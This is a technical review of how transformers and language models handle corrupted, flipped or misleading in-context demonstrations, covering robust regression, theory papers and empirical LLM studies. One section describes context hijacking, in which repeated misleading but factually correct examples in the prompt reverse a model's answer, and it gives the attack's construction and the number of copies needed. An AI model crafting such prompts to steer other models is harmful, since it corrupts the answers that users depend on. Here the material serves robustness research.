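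Lutz and colleagues retrained the networks with each label changed to a random wrong class 30% of the time. The weights had the same structure, and accuracy was comparable to that of logistic regression and a support vector machine. Their explanation is that correct labels reinforce each other while wrong ones spread over the other classes and mostly cancel.

With K classes, the counterpart of the factor 1 − 2p is 1 − pK/(K − 1). The average label is the right class multiplied by this factor, plus a constant spread over all classes. The networks remove the constant by subtracting the mean over classes. For K = 3, the factor is 0.55 at p = 0.3 and stays positive until two thirds of the labels are wrong.

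That calculation covers only one averaging step with weights that ignore the labels. In the extracted recursion, the attention weights also depend on the labels, so a mislabelled demonstration attends to the wrong group and moves toward it. The paper's main theorem assumes that every demonstration of the query's class is closer to the query than any demonstration of another class, and a few flipped labels would usually violate this. The evidence for robustness is therefore experimental. It comes from networks trained with 30% wrong labels and does not show how a network trained on clean prompts would handle flipped labels.

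### Flips that turn the direction

The argument holds only if the flips are unrelated to the inputs. For example, if the inputs are two-dimensional standard Gaussian and the class is the sign of x₁, flipping a quarter of the labels at random doesn't change the direction of the fit. Flipping the labels of all points where x₁ and x₂ are both positive affects the same number of labels, but it changes the average of yx from (0.8, 0) to (0.4, −0.4). The fit then turns by 45 degrees and misclassifies a quarter of new points, however long the prompt.

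An attacker who knows the query can do this with far fewer examples. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* starts with an example from GPT-2, which completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". If the prompt first repeats the true statement that Nadal is not good at playing basketball, the model may answer "basketball". The 12-layer version switched after 2 repetitions, the 24-layer version after 8 and the 36-layer version after 11.

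The paper models this as linear classification. To build a hijacking example, it projects the query x_query perpendicularly onto the boundary between the classes, which gives a point x⊥, and gives x⊥ the opposite label. The example counts as factually correct because a point just across the boundary has that label. The prompt repeats this example many times.

A few hijacking copies can outweigh hundreds of clean demonstrations. Suppose the averaging classifier gets a prompt in 20 dimensions with 400 clean demonstrations, and the query lies at a typical distance of 0.67 from the boundary. The clean demonstrations add about 0.8 · 400 · 0.67 ≈ 214 to the query's score for the right class. Each hijacking copy subtracts ‖x⊥‖², about 19, so 12 copies are enough on average to reverse the answer. Flipping 12 of the 400 labels at random would make almost no difference. Least squares gives repeated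 inputs less weight, but about 25 copies are still enough to reverse its answer.

The paper's test prompts contain no clean demonstrations at all. Its model resists only because of what it learned in pretraining, where the weight vectors cluster around a common direction β. The authors show that an L-layer linear transformer can carry out L gradient steps from any starting point, and derive that the best starting point is a multiple of β. The best step size is of order 1/(NL), up to logarithms, where N is the length of the training prompts. Running those steps on k hijacking copies gives an error of at most

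c₁ − c₂(1 − a/L)^L,

where a is of order kd/N, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The bound rises with more copies and falls with longer training prompts and more layers. The authors conclude that depth makes models more robust because each layer takes a smaller, more careful step.

In the formula, however, depth has only a small effect, because the total step size over all layers hardly depends on L and (1 − a/L)^L quickly approaches a limit as L grows. For a = 0.5, it is 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two, 0.600 with 12 and 0.603 with 24. The difference between 12 and 24 layers is too small to explain why the 24-layer GPT-2 needed four times as many repetitions as the 12-layer one.

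The experiments show a clearer benefit from depth. They used linear transformers and GPT-2-style models of several depths, trained on clean prompts in 20 dimensions. As hijacking copies were added, the accuracy of the linear models fell toward 50%, but in both families the deeper models stayed accurate through more copies. Linear models trained on longer prompts also withstood more copies, and queries closer to the boundary were easier to hijack. The tests on the released GPT-2 models are weaker evidence about depth, because the larger versions are also wider and have more parameters. The averages also exclude every case in which the model never switched, so they leave out some of the most robust behaviour.

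Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth in regression, but their prompts still contained more than 30 clean demonstrations, and a robust model had to give the altered ones less weight. In the hijacking setup, the prompt has no clean demonstrations, and a deeper model can do better simply by moving more slowly away from what it learned in pretraining, which would not help it tell good demonstrations from bad ones.

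## Can a transformer correct for corrupted demonstrations?

To correct for corrupted demonstrations, a transformer has to give a pair less weight when its label disagrees with the rest of the prompt. Least squares and GD++ can't do this, because their weights on the labels depend only on the inputs.

No method whose prediction is linear in the labels can ignore bad ones. If an error in any single label left the prediction unchanged, then by linearity errors in several labels at once would too. Since adding an error to each label can turn any set of labels into any other, the method would predict zero for every prompt, as it does when all the labels are zero. A useful linear method must therefore let wrong labels affect its prediction, and on a prompt with two rules the result is the average (1 − ε)w + εv. A method that does better must use weights that depend on the residuals, the gaps between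 the labels and a fit.

### Fit, compare, refit

Suppose (2, 4) in the running example becomes (2, −2). The least-squares slope falls to 1.14, and the residuals are 0.86, −4.29 and 2.57. The corrupted pair has the largest residual in absolute value. If we drop that pair and refit the other two, the slope is 20/10 = 2, which matches the clean rule.

A gentler version keeps every pair but reduces the weight of those with large residuals. *Registration Techniques for Deformable Objects* (2021) gives the standard Huber weights, in which a pair with residual r has weight 1 if |r| is at most a threshold δ, and δ/|r| otherwise. With δ = 1, repeatedly refitting the example with these weights gives slopes of 1.48, 1.68 and 1.79, and further rounds approach 1.8. At that slope, the upward pull of the two clean pairs balances the downward pull of the corrupted pair. The corrupted pair's pull stops growing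 once its residual exceeds δ, so the Huber slope would still be 1.8 if its label were −200 instead of −2. The least-squares slope would then be about −27.

*Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution* sets the threshold high enough that clean pairs always keep their full weight. This preserves the accuracy of least squares on clean pairs but gives corrupted pairs more influence on the estimate.

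*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares three methods on one heavily contaminated data set whose true line is y = 2.00x + 5.00. Least squares gave y = 1.02x + 9.81 and Huber reweighting gave y = 1.90x + 5.58. RANSAC, which fits lines to small random subsets and keeps the line that passes close to the most points, gave y = 2.05x + 4.94.

The largest residual can also belong to a clean pair. If the corrupted pair is (3, −6), the least-squares slope is −0.57 and the residuals are 2.57, 5.14 and −4.29. The corrupted pair has the largest input, so it pulls the fit toward itself and reduces its own residual. The largest residual comes from the clean pair (2, 4), and dropping that pair makes the slope −1.6. Huber's method with δ = 1 doesn't determine a single slope, since every slope from −1.67 to 1 gives the same minimum loss. Counting agreements still works here, because two of the three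 pairs have a slope of 2.

*Adversarial robust weighted Huber regression* (2021) handles such pairs by reducing the weight of unusual inputs and then running a Huber fit. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) alternates least squares with a more elaborate reweighting, and its average error on clean labels does not depend on how large the corrupted labels can be.

### Limits that apply to every method

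When corrupted pairs may have any inputs and labels, Diakonikolas and colleagues' limit leaves an error of order εσ even in a long prompt. It comes from label noise, which makes two similar rules hard to tell apart. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the pairs can then add pairs to data from each rule so that the two prompts look the same. For standard Gaussian inputs and Gaussian label noise, this is possible whenever the distance between the two weight vectors is at most

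2σ · tan(πε / (2(1 − ε))).

At ε = 0.1, the two rules are 0.35σ apart. A method that receives the same data under both rules must give the same answer, so its error is at least 0.18σ for one of them, however long the prompt is. For small ε, this minimum error is about 1.6εσ.

The bias of least squares, ε‖v − w‖, has no upper limit. With 20 dimensions, a typical w of length 4.5 and a tenth of the labels flipped, the bias is about 0.9. If σ = 1, the minimum error is 0.18, so a robust method could remove at most about 80% of the bias. If σ = 0.1, it could remove at most about 98%.

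The tangent becomes infinite at ε = 1/2. If a prompt contains (1, 2), (2, 4), (1, −2) and (2, −4), the slopes 2 and −2 each fit two pairs exactly, and nothing in the prompt shows which slope the query follows. Adding more pairs in the same proportions would not help. The model would need other information, such as a few pairs known to be clean or knowledge from pretraining about which rules are likely.

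### A layer that limits residuals

Linear transformers can't reweight individual pairs by their residuals, but transformers with a nonlinearity can. *Transformers as Statisticians* proves that a transformer with L + 1 layers can approximate L steps of gradient descent on a broad class of smooth convex losses, with an error that grows only linearly with L. The proof replaces the softmax in attention with the ReLU function, max(0, t).

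The Huber loss appears to belong to this class, and its gradient step is easy to build from ReLUs. If r = w·x − y, the step needs r limited to the range from −δ to δ, which equals

max(0, r + δ) − max(0, r − δ) − δ.

With δ = 1, a residual of 0.2 gives 1.2 − 0 − 1 = 0.2, so it is unchanged. A residual of 5.6 gives 6.6 − 4.6 − 1 = 1. Three attention heads, one for each term, could multiply their terms by x and sum the products over the demonstrations.

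The best evidence that training can find such weights is the Student-t noise test by Cao and colleagues. However, each prompt in that test had a single rule with independent noise, which is an easier case than a prompt in which the bad labels agree with each other.

### Choosing an estimator for the whole prompt

*Transformers as Statisticians* also proves that one transformer can run different algorithms on different prompts, which it calls in-context algorithm selection. There are two mechanisms:

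- **Validation.** The transformer sets aside some of the demonstrations, fits the rest in several ways (for example, ridge regression with different penalties), and uses the fit with the smallest error on the pairs it set aside.
- **Testing.** The transformer computes a summary statistic of the demonstrations and uses it to decide, for example, between linear regression for numerical labels and logistic regression for classes.

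In the experiments, each prompt had label noise of either σ = 0.1 or σ = 0.5. A single trained transformer came close to the best possible error at both levels. With 20 demonstrations, it beat ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Transformers trained on only one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other.

In this setup, the rule is drawn once per prompt, and every demonstration follows it. The transformer adjusts how it treats the prompt as a whole, similar to how Vladymyrov and colleagues' linear transformers rescale by noise level. This does not identify the bad pairs.

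Validation could even make a transformer choose the biased fit, because the pairs set aside for validation mix the same two rules as the rest of the prompt. Suppose a fraction ε of the pairs follow the corrupted rule v and the rest follow the clean rule w. The candidates are w and the average (1 − ε)w + εv, which is the least-squares fit. With unit-variance inputs and exact labels, the average squared validation error is ε‖v − w‖² for w and ε(1 − ε)‖v − w‖² for the average. For ε = 1/4, the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.19, so validation selects the average. Absolute error would favor the clean rule whenever ε is below one half, because the errors of the two candidates are in the ratio ε to 2ε(1 − ε), or 0.25 to 0.375 for ε = 1/4. A transformer that selects an estimator by validation therefore needs a robust measure of error as well as a robust candidate.

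### One rule per prompt, from a known list

Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, trained transformers on prompts whose rule came from a fixed list of m weight vectors. Each prompt used one rule throughout. The predictor with the lowest expected error averages the rules on the list, giving rule wⱼ a weight proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ(wⱼ·xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (2σ²)).

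They prove that a transformer can compute this exactly. It finds each rule's residual on every pair, sums the squared residuals for each rule, passes the totals through a softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average the rules' predictions.

This predictor uses residuals, so it would resist some corruption even though it is designed for clean prompts. Suppose the list contains the slopes 2 and −1, σ = 1, and the prompt is (1, 2), (2, −2), (3, 6). The squared residuals add up to 36 for the slope 2 and to 90 for the slope −1. The weight on 2 is then e²⁷ times the weight on −1, a factor of more than a hundred billion, and the prediction is almost exactly the clean one. Least squares would give a slope of 1.14.

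For a long prompt with unit-variance inputs, the sum of squared residuals is smallest for the rule nearest to (1 − ε)w + εv, so the predictor rounds the least-squares fit to the nearest rule on its list. If w and v are both on the list and no other rule lies closer, it returns w whenever ε is below one half. The list provides information that the prompt lacks. If the task's rule is not on the list, rounding produces a wrong rule.

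In Pathak and colleagues' experiments, 12-layer transformers in 20 dimensions learned lists of 5 and 20 rules. They did as well as, or nearly as well as, predictors that were given the true list, and much better than least squares. In every setting, the transformer's answers were closer to the optimal predictor's than to those of any other algorithm tested. Transformers trained on only 15,000 to 60,000 prompts came close to the best specialised algorithms for the problem. Multiplying the inputs by 0.33, 0.5 or 2 at test time did limited damage, but larger changes did more.

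These lists are short enough to memorise, since neither exceeds the threshold of d rules that Lu and colleagues found for learning a general method. The experiments also compare the transformer with the optimal predictor on prompts that follow one rule, so they don't show that a trained model would round the same way on a mixed prompt.

### A different rule for each demonstration

Jin and colleagues study prompts in which each demonstration's rule is drawn separately from K possible weight vectors. The prompt does not indicate which rule each demonstration follows.

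The classical method for this problem is expectation–maximisation (EM). It starts with a guess for each rule and alternates two steps. The first uses the residuals to estimate the probability that each pair came from each rule. The second refits every rule, weighting each pair by that probability. For example, with the pairs (1, 2), (2, −2), (3, 6), starting slopes of 1 and −0.5, and a noise level of 1, the first step assigns (1, 2) to the first rule with probability 0.93, (2, −2) to the second with probability above 0.99, and (3, 6) to the first with probability close to 1. Refitting gives slopes of 2.00 and −0.95, close to the true values of 2 and −1. With a poor starting guess, EM can settle on the wrong rules.

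Jin and colleagues prove that a transformer with four attention heads per layer can run EM, taking several gradient steps instead of refitting exactly each time. How well this works depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as the smallest distance between two rules divided by the standard deviation of the label noise. Their most detailed result covers two equally common rules that are exact opposites. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors from the error.

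| | High signal-to-noise ratio | Low signal-to-noise ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error of the estimated rule | √(d/n) | (d/n)^(1/4) |
| Layers needed | log(n/d) | √(n/d) · log log(n/d) |
| Error at n = 100d | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Growth in layers from n = 100d to n = 10,000d | 2 times | about 15 times |

The boundary between the two columns is a ratio of order (d/n)^(1/4), so a longer prompt can move a problem from the low column to the high one. The theorem requires the rules to be further apart when there are more than two of them or their shares are unequal. The required distance grows with the ratio of the largest share to the smallest. This ratio is 9 when one pair in ten is corrupted.

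The construction separates the rules inside the network, but its output layer combines them again, so the answer is still biased. With two opposite rules, the second-to-last layer holds an estimate of one of them. Jin and colleagues score the prediction against a query label drawn from the same mixture as the demonstrations, so the best linear prediction is again the average of the rules, (1 − ε)w + εv when there are two. Their theorem bounds the distance from that average.

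They also prove that, if the rules average to zero, training a single linear attention layer from a suitable starting point reaches the lowest possible loss. On long prompts, this layer also predicts the average of the rules.

The simulations used four-layer transformers in 32 dimensions, with 2 to 20 rules. Errors were larger with a low signal-to-noise ratio and with more rules. The transformers did well from random starting weights, while EM depends on its starting guess. But the researchers generated the rules once and kept them fixed. If every prompt used the same rules, a transformer could store their average in its weights and predict well without reading the demonstrations, so these results are weak evidence that it learned to run EM.

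A model can only learn to return the clean answer if training rewards it for doing so. Anwar and colleagues used adversarial training, which made their models much harder to hijack. *Transformers Can Perform Distributionally-robust Optimisation through In-context Learning* also reports that transformers trained on suitable tasks can learn a range of function classes in context despite several types of perturbation.

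### When a hidden cause affects both the input and the label

A hidden confounder is an unobserved quantity that influences both the input and the label. For example, a restaurant's location may affect what its reviews say and how popular it is. The confounder affects every pair and makes the label errors correlate with the inputs, so a robust method has no clean majority of pairs to rely on.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, use the model

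x_j = r_j·e + κ_j and y = w·x + e,

where e is the confounder, κ_j is independent noise of variance 1, and r_j is the strength of confounding in coordinate j. The goal is to predict w·x_query, the part of the label that the input itself causes.

In one dimension, if e has variance σ², least squares on a long prompt has a bias of rσ²/(1 + r²σ²). For σ² = 0.5, that is 0.22 at r = 0.5 and 0.33 at r = 1. It is again 0.33 at r = 2, because stronger confounding also makes the inputs larger. On a long prompt, the effective predictor of a linear attention layer trained on clean prompts averages

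c[w + σ²(1 + r·w)r].

With w = 2, r = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the term in brackets is 3.5, the least-squares slope is 2.33, and the true slope is 2.

Wang and colleagues ask what happens when the pretraining prompts are also confounded. They first construct reference weights that would give unbiased predictions, and then prove two theorems about a single linear attention layer:

- The trained weights deviate from the reference weights by a term proportional to r_j plus a term that remains when r_j is zero. They measure the deviation through the gradient of the training loss.
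- The bias in coordinate j of the effective predictor is, with high probability, at least r_j times a factor that grows with the sum of all the strengths, plus a remainder.

They summarise this as a bias proportional to the strength of confounding. That holds for one coordinate if the others stay fixed, but if all the strengths double, the main term of the bound grows fourfold. They also argue that, unlike with least squares, the bias can cancel when the strengths sum to zero. But a zero sum only makes the lower bound small, which doesn't rule out a large bias.

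The reference weights also contain the true w, which changes from prompt to prompt, so no fixed network could have these weights for every prompt. They are useful as a benchmark, but better training could not reach them. In pretraining here, the model is also scored against confounded labels, for which the biased prediction is more accurate.

### Correcting with a few clean examples

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Double-Debiasing, requires a few examples without confounding, which might come from a randomised experiment. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and prompts it twice:

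1. Prompt the model with the clean examples and record its prediction for each one.
2. Replace each label with the residual, the label minus that prediction, and prompt the model again.

The second answer estimates the residual of the first, so the corrected prediction is presumably the sum of the two. A second attention layer that fits the first layer's residuals uses the same idea.

Suppose the model returns a fraction c of the correct slope on clean examples. The first pass gives cw, the second pass, run on the residuals, gives c(1 − c)w, and the total is (2c − c²)w. With c = 0.656, the bias falls from 34% of w to 12%, and a third pass would reduce it further. But a second pass would not help if the model always added the same vector b to its slope. The residuals would then have a slope of −b, the second pass would return −b + b = 0, and the total would still be w + b.

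The proof that the corrected predictions are unbiased assumes that the second pass solves the regression on the residuals exactly. A model that could do this for any labels would also fit the clean examples correctly on the first pass, so the method is most useful for models that fit their prompts imperfectly. The natural comparison is a direct least-squares fit to the same clean examples.

The table gives prediction errors on nonlinear data for deeper transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers. In each column, the strength of confounding is multiplied by a constant.

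| Model | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 layers | 0.280 | 0.370 | 0.475 | 0.600 |
| 5 layers, corrected | 0.115 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.260 |
| 7 layers | 0.320 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 7 layers, corrected | 0.135 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.290 |

The correction removes about 60% of the error throughout. Errors rise steadily with confounding, but a fourfold increase in its strength only slightly more than doubles them. Depth does not help, and the seven-layer model does worse than the five-layer one in every column.

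Wang and colleagues also tested the method on Yelp reviews, predicting a restaurant's popularity on a scale of about 0 to 100 and its rating from 1 to 5 stars. An uncorrected LLaMA language model had an average absolute error of 23.8 for popularity and 0.46 for ratings. With 60 clean examples, the correction reduced these errors to 16.7 and 0.16. With 15 examples, the errors were 22.8 and 0.36, worse than the 21.2 and 0.24 of the better of two existing causal methods. The correction needed 30 examples to beat both methods on both tasks.

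In practice, some of the supposedly clean examples may be confounded too. When all of them were weakly confounded, the method needed between 1.3 and 2.6 times as many to reach the same error. If a fraction ε of them is confounded with average strength r̄, Wang and colleagues bound the bias by a constant times

1/√((1 − ε)nλ) + ε·r̄,

where n is the number of examples and λ measures how well their inputs cover all directions. They conclude that the bias becomes negligible as n grows or as ε shrinks. But the term ε·r̄ does not depend on n, so adding examples with the same share of confounding does not remove it. The mixture bias reappears in the data meant to correct for bias.

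An alternative is an instrumental variable, a measured quantity z that affects the input but is uncorrelated with the confounder. In one dimension, the estimated slope is the sum of z·y divided by the sum of z·x, and the confounder drops out on average. Liang and colleagues showed that transformers can do this kind of regression in context. The method needs no clean examples, but the instrument has to be valid and reasonably strong.

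### Correct labels and a misleading feature

Demonstrations can mislead a transformer even when every label is correct. In a photo collection, for example, most waterbirds may appear over water and most landbirds over land. The background is then a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the demonstrations but may not do so for the query.

A least-squares classifier would use the background. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, one feature (the bird) equals the label plus standard Gaussian noise, and another (the background) is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of demonstrations. On a long prompt, least squares gives the bird a weight of 0.26 and the background a weight of 0.59. It correctly classifies 99.9% of birds on their usual background but only 11% of birds on the other background. Using the bird alone, it would classify 84% of each group correctly.

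Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2026), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained transformers with 80 million parameters on this kind of task. Their main data set, Waterbirds, consists of bird photos with land or water backgrounds. A pretrained vision model converted each image into a vector of 768 numbers. Each prompt held up to 512 images, and 10% of the images in each class had the background unusual for that class. The researchers tested the models on queries in which bird and background were unrelated, and reported accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

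With ordinary training, the model did not use the demonstrations in its prompt. Its accuracy was 87% with 4 demonstrations and 85% with 512. Every training prompt posed the same task, so the model could store the answer in its weights. Shuffling the 768 coordinates differently for each prompt forced it to use the demonstrations.

The researchers then changed the training target. After every demonstration, they inserted a query from a set in which bird and background were unrelated, and adjusted the attention so that these queries could not affect the rest of the prompt. A model that relied on the background would now make mistakes during training. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 512 demonstrations. Both transformers used shuffled coordinates. Waterbirds-severe adds a strong background signal to each image vector. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a person is blond, and sex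 is the spurious feature.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, ordinary training queries | 92.6% | 77.5% | 26.0% |
| Transformer, balanced training queries | 92.0% | 90.2% | 68.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.4% | 71.2% | 37.8% |
| Classifier trained for average accuracy | 88.5% | 75.7% | 49.9% |
| GroupDRO | 91.1% | 86.9% | 61.5% |

GroupDRO trains a classifier to do well on the group where it performs worst, and requires a group label for each demonstration. Balanced queries helped greatly on two data sets but made no difference on the third, Waterbirds, probably because the vision model's vectors carry little information about the background.

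With only 16 demonstrations from Waterbirds-severe, the transformer trained on balanced queries still reached 76%, while all three conventional methods were below 4%. A prompt that short probably contained no bird on the wrong background, so it didn't show which feature mattered. The transformer must have learned to ignore the background during pretraining.

That knowledge did not transfer. A model trained with balanced queries on Waterbirds misclassified every minority image in Waterbirds-severe. Worst-group accuracy was 9% when the task was to identify the background, which made the bird the spurious feature.

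Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore trained on many tasks, using pairs from 191 categories of plants and animals. They created spurious features by copying a random set of up to 199 coordinates from images of one class into a minority of images of the other. They also gave the model each demonstration's group and sometimes used an earlier demonstration as the query. On categories not used in training, the model reached 99% accuracy on minority images, about the same as GroupDRO. On Waterbirds with 256 demonstrations, it reached 92%, compared with 90% for GroupDRO.

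The model reached 2% on Waterbirds-severe, while GroupDRO reached 79%. When the researchers varied the strength of the added background signal, the model performed adequately until the signal was about 40% as long as a typical image vector. The copied features in its training tasks affected only some coordinates, while the added signal was strong and spread over the whole vector. GroupDRO fits a new classifier to every prompt, so its answer does not depend on which spurious features appeared in pretraining.

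## Do language models and tabular models show the same bias?

If a deployed model used its demonstrations the way least squares does, we could predict how corrupted ones would affect it. The average fit would move by ε(v − w), so the effect would grow with the share of corrupted demonstrations in the prompt. Their position would not matter, because the fit depends only on sums over the demonstrations. A single corrupted demonstration with an ordinary input would pull the answer slightly toward its own rule.

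Language models differ from the models in the regression experiments in two ways that affect these predictions. They have already learned many tasks before they are given a prompt, and they output words or whole numbers, so their output can jump from one rule's answer to another's without passing through the values in between.

### Wrong labels and prior knowledge

A least-squares classifier fitted to film reviews with random labels has an average slope of zero, so on average it does no better than chance. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of random labels on language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using up to 26 datasets and 16 demonstrations per prompt. Random labels lowered scores by at most 5 points for nearly all models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

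Making every label wrong often lowered scores only slightly further. MetaICL, a model with extra training on in-context tasks, kept 92% of the gain from demonstrations in classification. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the gain on multiple-choice questions, but its classification score fell by nearly 10%. Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. These models seem to have used the demonstrations mainly to identify a task they had already learned and the format of its answers.

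Larger models rely more on the labels in their prompts. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class. The accuracy of small models stayed roughly flat and often remained at or above 50%, even with every label flipped. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Following the flipped labels completely would have lowered it to 9.7%, so its accuracy fell about 84% of the way to that level.

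When every label is wrong, the prompt contains no clean demonstration, and only knowledge from pretraining can supply the clean answer. The test therefore measures how a model weighs the prompt against what it already knows. A small change to ridge regression captures this. Suppose the model shrinks its fit toward a rule w₀ from pretraining instead of toward zero. With n demonstrations, unit-variance inputs, a share p of flipped labels and a penalty λ, the fit is on average about

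w₀ · [(1 − 2p)n + λ] / (n + λ).

If λ is much larger than n, the fit never changes sign and accuracy stays flat. If λ equals n, the fit shrinks to zero when every label is wrong, and the answers become guesses. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models in the study likewise fell to chance but not below it. If λ is a quarter of n, the answers reverse when over 62.5% of the labels are wrong.

Prior knowledge is only part of the explanation. Wei and colleagues also replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", which removes most of the help from pretraining. Large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost a lot, so the small models were also worse at learning a rule from the prompt.

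*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found a similar weakness in more recent small models. With inverted demonstrations, their predictions matched the inverted label 51.6% of the time on IMDB film reviews and 52.6% on SST-2, another sentiment dataset, which is close to chance. The paper also stresses that the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero, but this rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the inverted one. No prediction can match both when there are only two labels, so the rate would be zero for any model.

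Training matters as well as size. When every label was flipped in Wei and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but versions with instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) never fell clearly below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training in which the labels are arbitrary symbols. This restored the ability to follow flipped labels at every model size, although the training data contained no flipped labels.

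### Does a larger model let in more noise?

Shi and colleagues explain the effect of size without any prior knowledge, using the rank r of a linear attention layer to stand for model size. For long training prompts, they approximate the error of the best rank-r layer on a prompt of n demonstrations as

B + (1/n)[(r + 1)A + rB + rσ²],

where A is the part of the average squared clean label that comes from the r directions the layer uses and B is the part that comes from the rest.

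According to the formula, adding a direction to the layer removes that direction's share of B but increases scatter. A larger layer therefore helps only if the added direction accounts for more than 1/(n − 1) of the average squared label, including noise. With 16 demonstrations, that is one fifteenth. Label noise increases the average squared label, which raises this threshold, so a smaller layer can do better on noisy prompts.

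Shi and colleagues also analyse a nonlinear task in which the label is the product of two hidden features, each +1 or −1. They measure model size by the number of attention heads. A small network covers only the k most important features, while a larger one covers all d. The small network's squared noise is (log₂k + 1)/(log₂d + 1) times the larger one's, or 5/11 for k = 16 and d = 1,024. This noise comes from irrelevant features rather than wrong labels.

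They then tested Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on five classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations per prompt and 1,000 evaluation prompts per dataset. With clean labels, the larger models were more accurate. As the share of flipped labels rose, the larger models lost much more accuracy, while the smaller models' accuracy stayed roughly flat and seldom fell below chance. The pattern was the same or stronger in models without instruction tuning.

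Rank can't explain the flat curves. Shi and colleagues' layer has no prior knowledge of the task, so flipping every label reverses the sign of every prediction at any rank, and 90% accuracy would fall to 10%. A strong prior explains small models' resistance to flipped labels better than a low rank does.

Rank is also a poor measure of a language model's size. The rank of one head's attention matrix can't exceed the head's dimension, which is 128 in the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The larger models have more heads and layers, so the head count in the second analysis is a better measure of size.

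Further evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who appended an irrelevant sentence to the original one in a demonstration and measured attention in the final layer on 100 prompts. The 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the original sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both. This shows that the larger model takes in more of the prompt, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how much the extra sentence changed its answers.

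### One wrong demonstration among several

Models can answer sentiment tasks from prior knowledge, so these tasks can't show how a model handles conflicting evidence. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) used two tasks that models can solve only from the prompt. In Operator Induction, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to infer which. In Fake Word Inference, the demonstrations translate invented words into colours and objects. Without demonstrations, four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were right 32% to 42% of the time on the first task and 3% to 8% on the second. With four clean demonstrations, they were right 82% to 99% of the time.

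When the researchers then corrupted one demonstration, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. The loss persisted with eight demonstrations, seven of which followed the correct rule. The models reasoned step by step before answering, so the failure is not limited to single-pass predictions.

One of their prompts can be checked against least squares. The demonstrations are 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, and the query is 6 ? 3. The third demonstration shows subtraction and the others show addition, so the right answer is 9 and the corrupted rule gives 3. A least-squares fit with the two digits as inputs gives 8.03, about a sixth of the way from 9 to 3.

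The language models made a different kind of mistake. When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer matched the corrupted operator 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. If the errors were spread evenly over the two wrong operators, the rate would be at most about 50%. These models apply one of the rules in the prompt, whereas least squares returns a compromise between them.

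Something like the mixture bias does appear in the models' probabilities. Jiao and colleagues asked the models to name the operator and decoded the prediction at each layer. In the latest layer they chart, the average probability of the correct operator was 0.53 with clean demonstrations and 0.39 with one of the four corrupted. The probability of the corrupted operator rose from zero to 0.22. The corrupted operator therefore received 36% of the probability on the two operators, although only 25% of the demonstrations followed it.

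Jiao and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect each operator. In prompts with one corrupted demonstration, the probes detected both the correct and the corrupted rule from the early and middle layers on, but confidence in an answer appeared only in the late layers. The researchers infer that the model creates a conflict early and resolves it late, sometimes wrongly. The probes are weak evidence of a conflict because they learned to detect whether any demonstration shows a given rule, and a model that went on to reject the corrupted rule would also need that information.

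Switching off attention heads gives more direct evidence. Jiao and colleagues looked for early heads that attend heavily to one position and react strongly to corruption there, and for late heads that shift support from the correct rule to the corrupted one. Disabling a few of either kind usually raised accuracy on corrupted prompts, while disabling random heads lowered it. The gain reached the "over 10%" reported in the abstract in only 2 of the 24 settings tested, and it was below 5% in 18. For Qwen3-4B it never exceeded 2%. These heads contribute to the failure but don't account for most of it.

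In other work, transformers recovered from bad items in a prompt. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained attention-only transformers on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers at test time. The larger model still continued half of the sequences correctly with 40% of the positions corrupted. Fine-tuning on moderately corrupted sequences raised that level to 90% without a measurable loss on clean ones. In pretrained language models, accuracy fell steadily as Garg and Beck corrupted more of the question text. They never gave a demonstration the wrong label, and a number outside a sequence's usual range is easier to spot than a plausible answer under another rule.

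### Correct demonstrations that mislead

Exact labels can't bias least squares when the true rule is linear, however unusual the inputs are, but this guarantee doesn't extend to language models. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the inputs of demonstrations and updated the labels where needed, so that every pair remained correct. For example, in a sentiment classification sentence calling a film wonderful, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" and the label from positive to negative.

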